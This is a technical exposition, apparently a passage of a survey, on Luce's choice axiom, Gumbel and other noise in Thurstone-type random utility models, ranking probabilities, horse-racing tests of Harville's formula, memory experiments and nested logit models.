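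The premise leads to Gumbel noise only if identical cups have independent noise. If all the cups of coffee shared one noise term, extra cups would never change the probability of choosing coffee, and every noise distribution would satisfy the premise. Shared noise is at least as plausible as independent noise, because a person's momentary taste for coffee could apply equally to every cup. One can therefore accept Yellott's assumption about behaviour and still reject Gumbel noise, by rejecting independence.

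Another property that singles out the Gumbel is that the winner's value has the same distribution whichever item wins. Fosgerau, Lindberg and colleagues (2015), in *Invariance of the distribution of the maximum*, illustrate this with people choosing where to have lunch. When one restaurant improves, it mainly attracts customers who were least happy elsewhere, so average satisfaction also rises among those who stay at the other restaurants. With Gumbel noise, it rises to the same level everywhere. They credit de Palma and Kilani (2007) with showing a converse, that among independent and identically distributed noise terms with a finite mean, only the Gumbel makes the winner's average value the same whichever item wins.

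### Ranking from worst to best

Someone ranking three tones by loudness can start with the loudest or with the softest. Rankings are reversible if an order such as loud, medium, soft has the same probability either way. Luce discovered in 1959 that this property, though it seems natural, conflicts with his axiom. Block and Marschak extended his result in 1960. They showed that the person must be indifferent among all the items if three conditions hold: choices and rankings in each direction come from a random utility model, the successive-choice assumption holds in both directions, and rankings are reversible.

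The proof for three items takes two steps. The first two conditions imply that choices of the best item follow weights v_i and that choices of the worst item follow some other set of weights. By reversibility, the person must name i as the better of i and j as often as they name j as the worse. The weights for choosing the worst item must therefore be 1/v_i. The second step is to calculate the probability of the order i, j, k in both directions. Starting with the best, it is

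v_i/(v_i + v_j + v_k) × v_j/(v_j + v_k)

and starting with the worst, it is

(1/v_k)/(1/v_i + 1/v_j + 1/v_k) × (1/v_j)/(1/v_i + 1/v_j)

Setting these equal and simplifying gives v_j² = v_i v_k. Since any of the three items can be in the middle, the square of each weight must equal the product of the other two, which is possible only if all three weights are equal.

The second expression also gave the probabilities for mirrored Gumbel noise, so the two columns of the earlier table show the same person ranking A, B and C from the top and from the bottom. The columns give the same probabilities for the orders A, B, C and C, B, A because B's weight satisfies the condition (2² = 4 × 1), but different probabilities for the other four orders.

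De Palma and Kilani reach the same conclusion without assuming that people build rankings by successive choices. They assume only that one probability distribution over rankings produces both the best and worst choices, and that both kinds of choice satisfy Luce's axiom. In the example, if the best choices follow weights 4, 2 and 1, C is the worst of the three with probability 64/105, but the axiom for worst choices would require 60/105.

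In 1980 Yellott traced Block and Marschak's result to the shape of the Gumbel distribution. The result had puzzled him because the choice axiom seems to have nothing to do with the direction of ranking. Picking the item with the lowest u_i + X_i is the same as picking the one with the highest −u_i − X_i, so choosing the worst item replaces the noise with its mirror image. The axiom could hold in both directions only if the noise and its mirror image were both Gumbel, which is impossible because the Gumbel distribution has a longer tail on the right than on the left.

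The conflict is small because the Gumbel distribution is only moderately skewed. Yellott reported from a computer search that, with three items, the probability of an order never differs by more than 0.05 between the two directions. The maximum is about 0.044, which occurs when the middle item has about 3.9 times the weight of each of the others, or when each of the others has about 3.9 times its weight. First-choice probabilities under ordinary and mirrored Gumbel noise can't differ by more than this either. Exponential noise is much more skewed and can produce a larger gap. In the earlier example where A beats each of B and C three times in four, mirroring the noise raises A's first-choice probability by 0.083 for the exponential but only by 0.043 for the Gumbel.

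Yellott thought that a difference of less than 0.05 would be practically impossible to detect in an experiment. That is too pessimistic if the weights are far apart and many people rank the items, as the estimate of about 75 rankings for weights 4, 2 and 1 shows, but he is right about items of similar quality. In Dansie's data from the vehicle trial, the three cars had nearly equal weights, and changing the direction would alter the expected number of people giving any order by at most about 8 out of 800.

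Yellott had also proposed a way around the conflict in 1977. When people look for the worst item, they might reverse the scores but not the noise, and pick the item with the highest −u_i + X_i. With Gumbel noise, both kinds of choice then satisfy the axiom, with weights v_i for the best and 1/v_i for the worst. In any pair, the probability of picking one item as best equals the probability of picking the other as worst. But best and worst choices no longer come from one set of values, and C is the worst of the three with probability 4/7, or 0.571, instead of 0.610. A large noise draw also makes an item more likely to be picked as either best or worst. This makes sense if the noise reflects how much an item stands out, but not if it reflects how much the person likes it at that moment.

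Someone who insists on reversibility can instead give up Gumbel noise. Yellott proved in 1980 that a Thurstone-type model is reversible for every number of items exactly when its noise is symmetric, as normal noise is. With some asymmetric noise, the model is reversible only up to a certain number of items. For example, noise with density (sin πx/πx)² × (1 + sin 6πx) makes the model reversible for three items but not for four.

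### Rankings identify no more than choices

Yellott began working on rankings because he hoped they could distinguish models that choices cannot. Rankings have far more free probabilities than choices do, so two types of noise that give the same probabilities for every choice might still give different probabilities for some rankings.

Yellott's 1980 theorem shows that if two Thurstone-type models are equivalent for choices among n items, they are also equivalent for rankings of n items, because the joint distribution of the noise differences determines both.

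The theorem assumes that the scores can vary freely while the noise distribution stays the same, so it doesn't contradict Yellott's example with four items. It also concerns exact probabilities, not how much data an experimenter needs. Rankings of A, B and C can't distinguish any two types of noise that choices could never distinguish, but they can distinguish Gumbel noise from mirrored Gumbel noise with about a quarter as many observations as choices require.

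### Dependent noise and other exceptions

The uniqueness theorem assumes that the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. The theorem fails without independence. For example, suppose each item starts with independent Gumbel noise, and we subtract the average of the noise terms from each one. The new noise terms add up to zero, so they are dependent, and they no longer have a Gumbel distribution. But the difference between any two noise terms is the same as before, so the choices still satisfy the axiom.

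In 1979 David Strauss found a general rule for models that give each item a fixed score plus noise, where the noise terms may depend on one another in any way. Two such models are equivalent for choices exactly when their noise differences have the same joint distribution, apart from the unit of the scores. Dependent noise therefore satisfies the axiom whenever its differences have the same joint distribution as those of independent Gumbel noise. Yellott used Strauss's rule in his work on rankings.

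De Palma and Kilani work with an example that they credit to Strauss, in which the probability that every item's value is at most x_i is

exp(−(sum of v_i e^(−αx_i))^(1/α))

where α is at least 1. If α = 1, the values are independent. If α = 2, any two of them have a correlation of 0.75. Each value on its own still has a Gumbel distribution, and the choice probabilities are still proportional to the weights v_i. This too is a case of noise that cancels, because the same joint distribution results from adding one shared random amount to independent Gumbel values with scale 1/α.

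The axiom and independent noise are therefore different assumptions. Bjorn and Vuong (1984) argue in *A Note on the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Probabilistic Choice Models* that the two have no necessary connection. Independent normal noise violates the axiom, and Strauss's correlated noise satisfies it.

A second exception arises because the winner depends only on the order of the values, which doesn't change when the same increasing function is applied to all of them. For example, raising e to the power of each noisy score turns u_i + X_i into v_i × e^(X_i), in which the noise multiplies the weight and is no longer Gumbel. Yellott notes that his theorems still apply to such models if some increasing function turns their values back into scores plus identically distributed noise. According to a result Michael Levine published in 1970, the essential condition is that the distribution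 functions of the items' values never cross.

Later authors dropped the assumption that values are scores plus identical noise and kept only independence. Fosgerau and colleagues give the example of a contest between research firms, which Baye and Hoppe studied in 2003. Each scientist independently produces an idea whose quality comes from the same continuous distribution, and the firm with the best idea wins. If three firms employ 4, 2 and 1 scientists, each of the seven is equally likely to have the best idea, so the firms win with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The axiom therefore holds for any continuous distribution of quality. Quality can even be limited to values between 0 and 1, because the distributions of the firms' best ideas differ in shape and not just by a shift.

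If F(x) is the probability that a single idea has quality at most x, the best idea of a firm with v scientists has quality at most x with probability F(x)^v. In *What independent random utility representations are equivalent to the IIA assumption?*, Dagsvik (2014) shows that Luce's formula requires each item's value to have a distribution of this form, with v as the item's weight. He assumes that the values are independent, that their distributions are smooth and depend only on the items' weights, and that the number of items is unlimited.

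His proof compares one item of weight w with m items of weight 1, all of which it must beat with probability w/(w + m). He measures values on a scale where an item of weight 1 is uniform between 0 and 1. If the item of weight w has value y on this scale, it beats all m rivals with probability y^m, so the average of y^m must be w/(w + m) for every m. By a theorem of Felix Hausdorff, these averages determine the distribution of a variable between 0 and 1, and the distribution function y^w gives the right ones. On the original scale, the distribution function for weight w is therefore the one for weight 1 raised to the power w. An increasing function turns any family of this kind into the Gumbel model, since raising the Gumbel distribution function to the power w only shifts it by log w.

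*A note on a recent paper by Dagsvik on IIA* (Lindberg and Smith, 2016) states that Per Olov Lindberg had reached essentially the same result in his 2012 thesis. He extended Yellott's idea of copies by letting the number of copies vary by item. His version allows the values to cover different ranges but needs a more complicated condition on their distributions. *Extreme values, invariance and choice probabilities* (Mattsson, Weibull and Lindberg, 2014) shows that a wider class of models, which includes the independent ones with this power property, also has simple formulas for choice probabilities.

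Both uniqueness proofs require an unlimited number of items. A counterexample in Lindberg's thesis shows that when choice sets cannot grow indefinitely, independent values can satisfy Luce's formula without being a transformed Gumbel model. By contrast, Yellott's theorem needs only three items, because it assumes that all items have the same noise distribution and that their scores can take any value.

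## Rankings when the noise is not Gumbel, 1973 to 2026

When the noise in a Thurstone-type model is not Gumbel, the probability of a ranking is an integral instead of a product of fractions. Using the product formula anyway produces errors whose size and direction depend on the noise. Horse racing provides enough data to measure these errors.

### The ranking integral

Let f be the density of the noise and F its cumulative function. Item A's value has density f(x − u_A), and B's value is below x with probability F(x − u_B). The probability that A wins against B and C is therefore a single integral over all x:

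P(A from {A, B, C}) = ∫ f(x − u_A) F(x − u_B) F(x − u_C) dx

A choice from twenty items also takes only one integral, with nineteen F's in it. A ranking requires one integral inside another:

P(A, B, C) = ∫ f(x − u_A) [∫ f(y − u_B) F(y − u_C) dy] dx

The inner integral runs over all y below x and gives the probability that B beats C while both are below A's value. Each further item adds another nested integral.

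The product formula would follow if, when A is highest, A's value gave no information about which of B and C is higher. The bracket would then equal P(B beats C) × F(x − u_B) × F(x − u_C). The first factor does not depend on x, so it could move outside the integral, leaving the probability that A wins. With Gumbel noise the split is exact, because the higher of two values has the same distribution whichever item it belongs to. With other noise, the probability that B is above C, given that both are below x, generally changes with x and has to stay inside the integral.

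### Exponential noise

An exact calculation is possible when the noise added to each score is exponential. In the Gumbel model, the waiting times are exponential instead. If A beats each of two equal rivals, B and C, with probability 2/3, the Bradley-Terry weights are 2, 1 and 1, so the axiom implies that A ranks first among the three with probability 1/2.

Let A's score be higher than the others by d, and let c = e^(−d). For B to beat A, B's noise must first exceed d, which has probability c. After that the contest is even, because exponential noise is memoryless. So B beats A with probability c/2, and c must be 2/3. If A's noise is x, each rival is below A with probability 1 − ce^(−x). Therefore

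P(A from {A, B, C}) = ∫ e^(−x) (1 − ce^(−x))² dx = 1 − c + c²/3 = 13/27

with the integral running from zero to infinity. A wins with probability 0.481 instead of 0.500, and each rival wins with probability 7/27. The odds of A against B, which were 2 to 1 in the pair, fall to 13 to 7, or about 1.86 to 1.

A's chance of beating C for second place changes in the other direction. A ranks above C with probability 2/3. This happens when A comes first or when the order is B, A, C, so the order B, A, C has probability 2/3 − 13/27 = 5/27. Once B has won, A therefore beats C for second place with probability 5/7, or 0.714, compared with 2/3 in the pair. The integral shows that the increase comes from cases where B wins with a low value. If B's value is only just above A's lowest possible value, A must lie in the narrow gap between the two, and C is almost certainly lower. If B's value is very high,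 it barely restricts A and C, and A's chance is close to 2/3.

### Normal noise

With normal noise of unit spread, a pairwise probability of 2/3 requires a score difference of 0.609. The probability that A beats both rivals is the integral of φ(x) × Φ(x + 0.609)², where φ is the standard normal density. It has to be evaluated numerically and comes to 0.516. The odds of A against B rise to 2.13 to 1, whereas they fall under exponential noise.

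After B wins, A comes second with probability only 0.622. This probability again depends on B's value. When B wins with a very low value, A and C must both have had unusually low draws, and A's advantage over C almost disappears.

In these examples, A's chance of winning falls as the noise becomes more skewed to the right, from normal to Gumbel to exponential.

### Gamma finishing times

R. J. Henery in 1983 and H. Stern in 1990 proposed a family of models that runs from Gumbel noise to normal noise. Each runner's finishing time has a gamma distribution with the same shape r but its own rate. If r is a whole number, the clocks from the Holman-Marley proof still apply, except that each clock rings repeatedly and its runner finishes on the r-th ring. Taking minus the logarithm of the finishing time gives a Thurstone-type model, with the logarithm of the rate as the score.

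Shape 1 gives the Plackett-Luce model. As the shape grows, the finishing time becomes a sum of many independent waits, so both it and its rescaled logarithm are nearly normal. Baker (2019) notes in *New order-statistics-based ranking models and faster computation of outcome probabilities* that the limit is Thurstone's Case V.

Take three runners whose clocks ring at rates 2, 1 and 1, with shape 2. Each ring comes from A's clock with probability 1/2 and from B's or C's with probability 1/4 each. A wins by reaching two rings while each rival has at most one. There are three kinds of race:

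- Neither rival has rung, with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
- Exactly one rival has rung, with probability 1/8 for B and 1/8 for C.
- Both rivals have rung once, with probability 3/32.

These add up to 19/32, or 0.594. Against B alone, A wins with probability 20/27, or 0.741. Under the axiom, pairwise odds of 20 to 7 would give A a probability of 20/34, or 0.588, of winning the three-way race, slightly below the correct 0.594.

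The product formula fails here because the clocks do not restart when B wins. At that moment A's clock has already rung once with probability 7/13, and C's with probability 5/13. Averaging over the possible combinations, A takes second place with probability 0.724. If both clocks had restarted, the probability would have been 0.741.

The next table compares the models with scores adjusted so that A beats each rival with probability 2/3 in every row. For shape 2, this makes A's rate 1.58 times that of each rival. The last column shows the product formula applied to the win probabilities in the second column.

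| Noise | A wins | A second, if B wins | The same, from win probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.481 | 0.714 | 0.650 |
| Gumbel (gamma shape 1) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Gamma times, shape 2 | 0.505 | 0.654 | 0.671 |
| Normal | 0.516 | 0.622 | 0.681 |

Someone who knows only how often each runner wins would therefore overestimate the favourite's chance of coming second if the noise is normal and underestimate it if the noise is exponential.

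### Harville's formula at the racetrack

Bettors face this problem when they bet on the order of finish. The betting shows how likely the public thinks each horse is to win, because the share of the money bet on a horse is an estimate of its win probability. David Harville's 1973 paper, reprinted as Harville (2008), used the product formula to get the other places from these shares. If p_i is the probability that horse i wins, then

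P(i first, j second) = p_i × p_j/(1 − p_i)

and a third horse k adds the factor p_k/(1 − p_i − p_j). Harville applied the results to 335 thoroughbred races.

Henery proposed in 1981 that running times are normally distributed. *A comparison between two models for predicting ordering probabilities in multiple-entry competitions* (Lo and Bacon-Shone, 1994) derives the systematic bias that Harville's formula should have for the strongest and weakest horses if Henery was right. An earlier report, *An Approximation to Ordering Probabilities of Multi-Entry Competitions* (Lo and Bacon-Shone, 1992), compares Henery's and Harville's models on results from Hong Kong and from the Meadowlands track in the United States. An exacta is a bet on the first two horses in order, a quinella on the first two in either order, and a trifecta on the first three in order. The table gives log-likelihoods, so a number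 closer to zero means a better fit.

| Bet and track | Races | Harville | Normal times | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta, Meadowlands | 510 | −1,875.8 | −1,859.6 | 16.1 |
| Quinella, Hong Kong | 4,153 | −13,619.3 | −13,589.6 | 29.7 |
| Trifecta, Meadowlands | 120 | −711.5 | −699.8 | 11.7 |
| Trifecta, Hong Kong | 1,809 | −10,748.0 | −10,667.3 | 80.7 |

Neither model has any free parameters once the win probabilities are known, so these gains are very strong evidence against Harville's product formula. The gain per race is small, however. For the Hong Kong trifectas, the normal model gave the actual result a probability about 5% higher, on average, than Harville's formula did. For the quinellas, which ignore the order of the first two, the improvement was less than 1%.

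### A correction for second and third place

The normal model was too slow for practical betting in 1992. Lo and Bacon-Shone found that a small change to Harville's formula reproduces its results closely. To work out who comes second, the changed formula raises every win probability to the power 0.76 before dividing by the total for the remaining horses. For third place, the power is 0.62. Powers below one bring the horses' probabilities closer together, so the favourite's chance falls and the outsiders' chances rise.

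Suppose a favourite wins a ten-horse race with probability 0.40, a second horse wins with probability 0.20, and each of eight outsiders wins with probability 0.05. The two formulas give the favourite these probabilities:

| Favourite finishes | Harville | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Third | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| In the first three | 0.83 | 0.73 |

A difference of ten percentage points matters a great deal to anyone betting that the favourite will finish in the first three.

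The corrected formula fits the results about as well as the normal model. On the Hong Kong trifectas its log-likelihood was −10,667.8, half a unit lower than the normal model's, and on the other three sets of bets it did slightly better than the normal model. It also approximates the normal model more closely than Henery's first-order Taylor series for the integral. Lo and Bacon-Shone compared each method's exacta probabilities with the exact normal ones using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Over 510 races, the divergence averaged 0.0200 for Harville's formula, 0.0131 for Henery's series and 0.0003 for the corrected formula.

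Under the normal model, the power for second place rises with the size of the field, from about 0.67 with four horses to 0.79 with fourteen in the Hong Kong data. It is 0.66 for the three-item example with normal noise in the earlier table.

Gamma finishing times need milder corrections and also fit Japanese races better. The next table gives the powers for several shapes and the log-likelihoods for the first three horses in 1,583 Japanese races.

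| Shape | Power for second | Power for third | Log-likelihood, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Harville) | 1 | 1 | −8,977.6 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −8,954.6 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.81 | −8,950.4 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.76 | −8,953.4 |
| Normal | 0.76 | 0.62 | −8,986.9 |

Gamma shape 4 fits best, and normal times do worse than Harville's formula. At the Meadowlands and in Hong Kong, no gamma shape that Lo and Bacon-Shone tried did better than normal times. So Gumbel noise is rejected in all three places, but the best replacement is not the same in all of them. According to Baker, Stern also found that shape 2 fitted horse races better than shape 1. Shape 2 is better suited to horses that often win but drop far back when they are not in contention.

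### Could the bettors be wrong?

These tests take the win probabilities from the betting, so a mistake by the public could look like a failure of the product formula. At many tracks the public bets too little on favourites and too much on outsiders. Lo and Bacon-Shone (2008), in *Probability and Statistical Models for Racing*, estimated this effect by assuming that a horse's true chance of winning is proportional to its share of the bets raised to some power. A power above one means that a favourite's chance of winning is higher than its share of the bets.

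At the Meadowlands the power was 1.12, based on 705 races. Correcting for this would raise the favourites' win probabilities and make Harville's formula exaggerate their chances of second place even more, so the betting bias offsets part of the formula's error. In Hong Kong the power was 1.04 at one track and 0.94 at the other. A power of 0.94 flattens the probabilities in the right direction, but much less than a power of 0.76 would. Lo and Bacon-Shone suggest that Hong Kong's betting is more accurate because its pools, at about $1.1 million a race, attract serious research. William Benter described one Hong Kong betting syndicate's work in 1994.

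The evidence from betting returns is weaker. *The Application of Ranking Probability Models to Racetrack Betting* (1995) revisits a betting system from 1981 that used Harville's formula and made a profit at two tracks. In their 2008 review, Lo and Bacon-Shone report that models with normal and gamma times gave better long-term returns at some tracks. They also cite a small study where Harville's formula did slightly better than the normal model for one type of bet.

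The same review tested whether weaker horses have more variable times, which would violate the assumption that the noise has the same distribution for every item. It found only marginal evidence that they do (p = 0.06) in 400 eight-horse races in Hong Kong. A model with correlated times gave an equally marginal result.

### Computing the integrals

Without the product formula, the probability of a ranking is much harder to compute. Simulation works for common events, such as a golfer finishing in the top ten, but not for complete rankings. With fifty equally good players, each finishing order has a probability of about 3 × 10^(−65), so a simulation would almost never produce the order that occurred. Ordinary numerical integration is also impractical, because a grid with 100 points for each of ten runners requires 10^20 evaluations.

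Baker's method avoids this by working backwards from last place. Let f_i now be the density of runner i's finishing time, and number the runners in finishing order. Start with the probability that the last runner finishes after time x, for every x on a grid:

S_n(x) = ∫ f_n(t) dt, over all t greater than x

Then find the probability that the last two finish after x in the right order, then the last three, and so on:

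S_i(x) = ∫ f_i(t) S_(i+1)(t) dt, over all t greater than x

When the calculation reaches the first runner, S_1 at the start of the race is the probability of the whole ranking. The method works because each layer depends on the runners ahead only through the time at which the previous runner finished. The number of steps is about the number of runners times the number of grid points, so the example with ten runners takes about 1,000 steps.

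To control the error, Baker converts times to a scale from 0 to 1, which does not change the order of finish. Repeating the calculation on a grid twice as fine and combining the two answers then cancels most of the remaining error. The grid must be somewhat finer when there are more runners, but Baker got good results with up to 70 or 80.

A fast method makes it possible to try other distributions. In one of Baker's new models, when a parameter is a whole number, each runner has several exponential clocks and finishes when the last one rings. In another, finishing times have a Pareto distribution, which has a longer tail than the exponential, and a special case gives logistic noise. Both families include the Plackett-Luce model.

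The simpler corrections remain useful. Pav (2019), in *Modeling of Ordinal Random Variables via Softmax Regression*, provides software that fits Harville's and Henery's models to race results using a form of logit regression.

One advantage of the Plackett-Luce model is that the log-likelihood of a set of rankings is concave in the scores. A theorem of András Prékopa implies that this holds whenever the logarithm of the noise density is concave, as it is for normal, exponential and Gumbel noise. But when the noise is not Gumbel, the analyst can no longer treat a ranking as a series of separate choices.

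### Loudness judgments

Psychologists have also run tests, though not all of them concern the shape of the noise. In *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model*, Kornbrot (1978) played tones to two students and asked them to identify each tone's loudness from eight levels spaced only half a decibel apart. Each student made at least 2,000 judgments in a neutral condition, and more in a second condition that penalised overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates.

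Luce had extended his formula to this task by making the probability of a response proportional to its similarity to the tone times a bias towards that response. In the Thurstone model, the listener compares the tone's noisy loudness with noisy boundaries between the levels. Luce's model fitted badly in the second condition, with chi-squares of 289 on 23 degrees of freedom for one student and 246 on 20 for the other. The Thurstone model with normal noise had chi-squares of 32 and 16.

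This result does not favour normal noise over Gumbel noise. Each judgment in the Thurstone model compares a tone with a boundary, so only the difference between two noise terms matters, and Gumbel noise makes that difference logistic. A logistic version of the model had a chi-square of 22, about as good a fit as the normal version's 20. Kornbrot argued that Luce's model failed because it ignores the order of the loudness levels. The experiment therefore counts against one application of Luce's formula, but not against the axiom for choices among items on offer.

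### Memory tests with more than two options

A direct test has to vary the number of options. Robinson, DeStefano and colleagues (2023) did this with visual memory in *How do people build up visual memory representations from sensory evidence?* In one experiment, 30 people saw five photographs of objects in quick succession and then had to pick the one object they had seen from a set of two, four or eight, in which all the others were new. Adding new objects makes the task harder but should not change how well a person remembers the old one, so if the model is right, the score difference between the old object and the new ones should stay the same.

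With Gumbel noise, the fitted score difference rose from 1.71 with two options to 1.96 with four and 2.30 with eight, while with normal noise it rose only from 1.42 to 1.61. When Robinson and colleagues required the score difference to be the same for any number of options, normal noise fitted better, with an average log-likelihood of −106.9 per person compared with −107.8. The two models fitted equally well when the difference could vary, so the advantage of normal noise came from its predictions about the effect of the number of options.

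Normal noise also fitted better in the other experiment, in which another 30 people remembered the colours of four circles and picked one from up to sixteen colours. With a single score difference, the average log-likelihoods were −562.2 for normal noise and −565.3 for Gumbel noise. The advantage of normal noise was modest for each person but consistent across people in both experiments.

An earlier study of hearing, by Michel Treisman and Andrew Faulkner (1985), was harder to interpret. Its six participants had to keep all the options in memory, so a longer list could itself have made their memory worse. Robinson and colleagues avoided this by showing all the options on the screen.

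In terms of the axiom, a score difference of 1.71 means that the typical person favoured the old object over a new one by 5.5 to 1 when only those two were on offer. With eight options, the odds of choosing the old object over any particular new one rose to about 10 to 1, although the axiom requires them to stay the same. The odds for the stronger item also rise under normal noise.

### Mirrored Gumbel noise in recognition memory

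*Extreme-Value Signal Detection Theory for Recognition Memory* proposes another alternative, mirrored Gumbel noise, and compares it with normal noise on several memory tasks, including ranking and forced choice. It reports that the mirrored model describes people's judgments well and with few parameters.

The argument for the mirrored model uses Yellott's idea of identical copies. Suppose a screen shows equal numbers of studied and new items, and a person must pick a new one. Picking the least familiar item reverses the mirrored noise back into ordinary Gumbel noise. The axiom then holds, so doubling both kinds of item leaves accuracy unchanged. If the person must pick a studied item instead, doubling should improve accuracy. For example, if accuracy is 75% with one item of each kind, the model predicts that with two of each kind it will be 75% for picking a new item and 84% for picking a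 studied one. With normal noise of equal spread, accuracy would improve by the same amount in both tasks. The proposal includes a new recognition-memory experiment, whose results supported the prediction that accuracy stays unchanged when people pick a new item.

*Are Recognition Decisions in Visual Working Memory Different...* applies the same test to memory over a few seconds. Participants studied combinations of shapes and colours, then half picked a studied item and the other half picked a new one. In both groups, accuracy seemed to increase with the number of items, which is expected under normal noise and counts against mirrored Gumbel noise. But the results were ambiguous, and the design had possible confounds.

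The photograph experiment of Robinson and colleagues does not settle the matter either. The observed odds with two options were 5.5 to 1. Given those odds, normal noise predicts odds of about 8 to 1 against any one new object with eight options, and mirrored Gumbel noise predicts about 12 to 1. The observed figure was 10 to 1, roughly halfway between them. This calculation is only a rough guide because it treats the average participant as a single person, but ordinary Gumbel noise, which predicts no change in the odds, is further from the data than either.

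## Mixed populations, correlated noise and human rankers, 1978 to 2026

The racing and memory tests mostly changed the shape of the noise while keeping it independent across items. Luce's axiom can also fail because similar items share some of their noise, or because the data combine people with different weights. Random utility models can describe both situations, but not a person who becomes more likely to choose an item when another is added.

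### Correlated noise and the nested logit

Two houses in the same town share a school system, a commute and many other things that an analyst hasn't measured. Someone who likes one house more than the analyst expected will probably like the other more too, so the noise terms for the two houses are correlated. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978) introduced the generalised extreme value family of models for such cases.

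Each model starts from a function G of the items' weights. Multiplying every weight by the same factor must multiply G by that factor, and G must grow without limit as any one weight does. The derivative of G with respect to one item's weight must never be negative. Differentiating that with respect to a second item's weight must never give a positive result, and the signs must go on alternating as more items are added. McFadden proved that for any such G, some random utility model has the choice probabilities

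P(i from S) = v_i × G_i/G

where G_i is the derivative of G with respect to v_i. Each item's noise is still Gumbel when taken alone. If G is simply the sum of the weights, every G_i equals 1 and the formula is Luce's.

The best-known other member of the family is the nested logit. The analyst sorts the items into groups of similar items, called nests, and picks a number λ between 0 and 1. For each group, let W be the sum of v_j^(1/λ) over the items j in it. G is the sum of W^λ over the groups, and the general formula becomes

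P(i from S) = W^λ/(sum of W^λ over all groups) × v_i^(1/λ)/W

where W in the numerator and in the last factor belongs to item i's group. The person behaves as if choosing a group and then an item within it. When λ is 1, the formula is Luce's. As λ approaches 0, items in the same group come to share all their noise, and only the best of them competes with the other groups. McFadden used 1 − λ as an index of similarity. The correlation between the noise terms of two items in a group is 1 − λ².

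If a train, a red bus and a blue bus have equal weights, the train's probability is 1/(1 + 2^λ). This is 0.333 when λ is 1 and 0.414 when λ is 0.5, and it approaches 0.5, the value implied by Debreu's objection, as λ approaches 0.

Suppose A, B and C have unequal weights of 4, 2 and 1, with B and C in one group with λ = 0.5 and A on its own. Raising the weights of B and C to the power 1/λ = 2 gives 4 and 1, which sum to W = 5, so W^λ is 2.236. A then wins with probability 4/(4 + 2.236).

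| Choice set | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.667 | 0.333 | |
| A and C | 0.800 | | 0.200 |
| B and C | | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| A, B and C | 0.641 | 0.287 | 0.072 |

The axiom holds within the group. The odds of B against C are 4 to 1 whether or not A is available, because the noise that B and C share cancels when they are compared. The axiom fails across groups, where adding C raises the odds of A against B from 2 to 1 to 2.24 to 1, because C takes a larger fraction of B's probability than of A's. The lecture slides *Generalized Extreme Value Models* give the general rule that the odds between items in two different groups depend on everything in those two groups and on nothing in any other.

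Pairwise data can sometimes reveal this kind of correlation. In the table, the product rule for pairs would require 2/3 × 4/5 × 1/5 to equal 1/3 × 1/5 × 4/5, but the first product is twice the second. Sharing noise makes B and C easier to tell apart, so B beats C more often than you would expect from their results against A. Pairwise data don't reveal the correlation between the two buses, because the buses have equal weights and every pair is even.

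Correlation alone does not violate the axiom. Strauss's correlated noise satisfies it, and is a nested logit with all the items in one group. Violations arise when some pairs of items are more correlated than others.

Correlated noise also affects rankings. If a person sorts the values of A, B and C, the probability of the order B, A, C is the probability that A beats C minus the probability that A comes first, which is 0.800 − 0.641 = 0.159. Once B has won, A takes second place with probability 0.159/0.287, or about 0.55, although A beats C with probability 0.80 when only those two are on offer. A's chance is lower because B's win suggests that the noise it shares with C was high. *A Framework for analyzing rank ordered panel data* (2006) develops a nested model for rankings and applies it to households in Shanghai that ranked conventional and alternative-fuel cars.

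An analyst can estimate λ from data and check whether it differs from 1, so the nested logit also tests the axiom. The test's reliability depends on the groups, which the analyst normally has to choose beforehand. Giving up the axiom also has a practical drawback. A city may have a hundred thousand dwellings, and nobody can record the attributes of all of them for every household. McFadden showed that if the axiom holds, an analyst can keep the dwelling a household chose plus a few others drawn at random, and estimate the coefficients as if the household had chosen from those alone. The shortcut requires the odds of choosing one dwelling over another to stay the same whatever else is for sale.

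### Populations with different weights

Suppose every person obeys the axiom exactly, but different people have different weights. Half of a town's commuters have weights 9, 1 and 1 for a car, a red bus and a blue bus, and the other half have weights 1, 9 and 9.

| Choice | Car lovers | Bus lovers | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, against one bus | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Car, from all three | 0.818 | 0.053 | 0.435 |
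| Each bus, from all three | 0.091 | 0.474 | 0.282 |

Across the whole town, commuters split evenly between the two options in every pair. An analyst who fitted weights to the pooled pairs would give all three options equal weight and predict that a third of commuters choose the car when all three are available. The true share is 0.435. The second bus takes few people from the car because those who like buses were already taking the first one.

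No check on the pooled pairs would have revealed the problem, because three evenly split pairs satisfy the product rule exactly. If the analyst could tell the two halves apart and fit weights to each, the pairwise-to-listwise extension would be right for both, and averaging its predictions would give 0.435. The error therefore comes from pooling. This matters for any data set that collects one or two comparisons from each of many people, which is how developers usually gather human judgments for reward models.

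Rankings from the town look polarised. The car comes first for 43.5% of commuters, last for 43.5% and in the middle for only 13%, whereas equal weights would put it in each place a third of the time. The successive-choice assumption also fails for the pooled data, even though each person satisfies it. Among commuters who rank the red bus first, only 23% put the car second, because people who favour one bus tend to like the other.

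This population is hard to distinguish from one in which everyone is alike but the buses share noise. A nested logit with equal weights and λ = 0.375 gives the same probabilities as the mixed town for every choice among the three. For three items, choice probabilities determine ranking probabilities in any random utility model, so the two also give every ranking the same probability. The analyst therefore cannot tell from these probabilities whether any individual violates the axiom.

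Asking the same people twice shows whether their tastes differ. In the mixed town, someone who picked the car over the red bus is probably a car lover, and picks the car over the blue bus with probability 0.82. If everyone were alike and drew fresh noise each time, that probability would be 0.50.

One person can also behave like a mixed population. In *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) describe models in which one person has several conflicting sets of scores, and say that each set could equally be read as a different person's.

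### When a new item helps an old one

Every random utility model satisfies a condition called regularity, including models with correlated noise or mixed populations. Regularity means that adding an item to a choice set never raises the probability of choosing any other item. It holds for mixed populations because if adding an item doesn't raise another item's probability for any person, it can't raise that item's share in the population.

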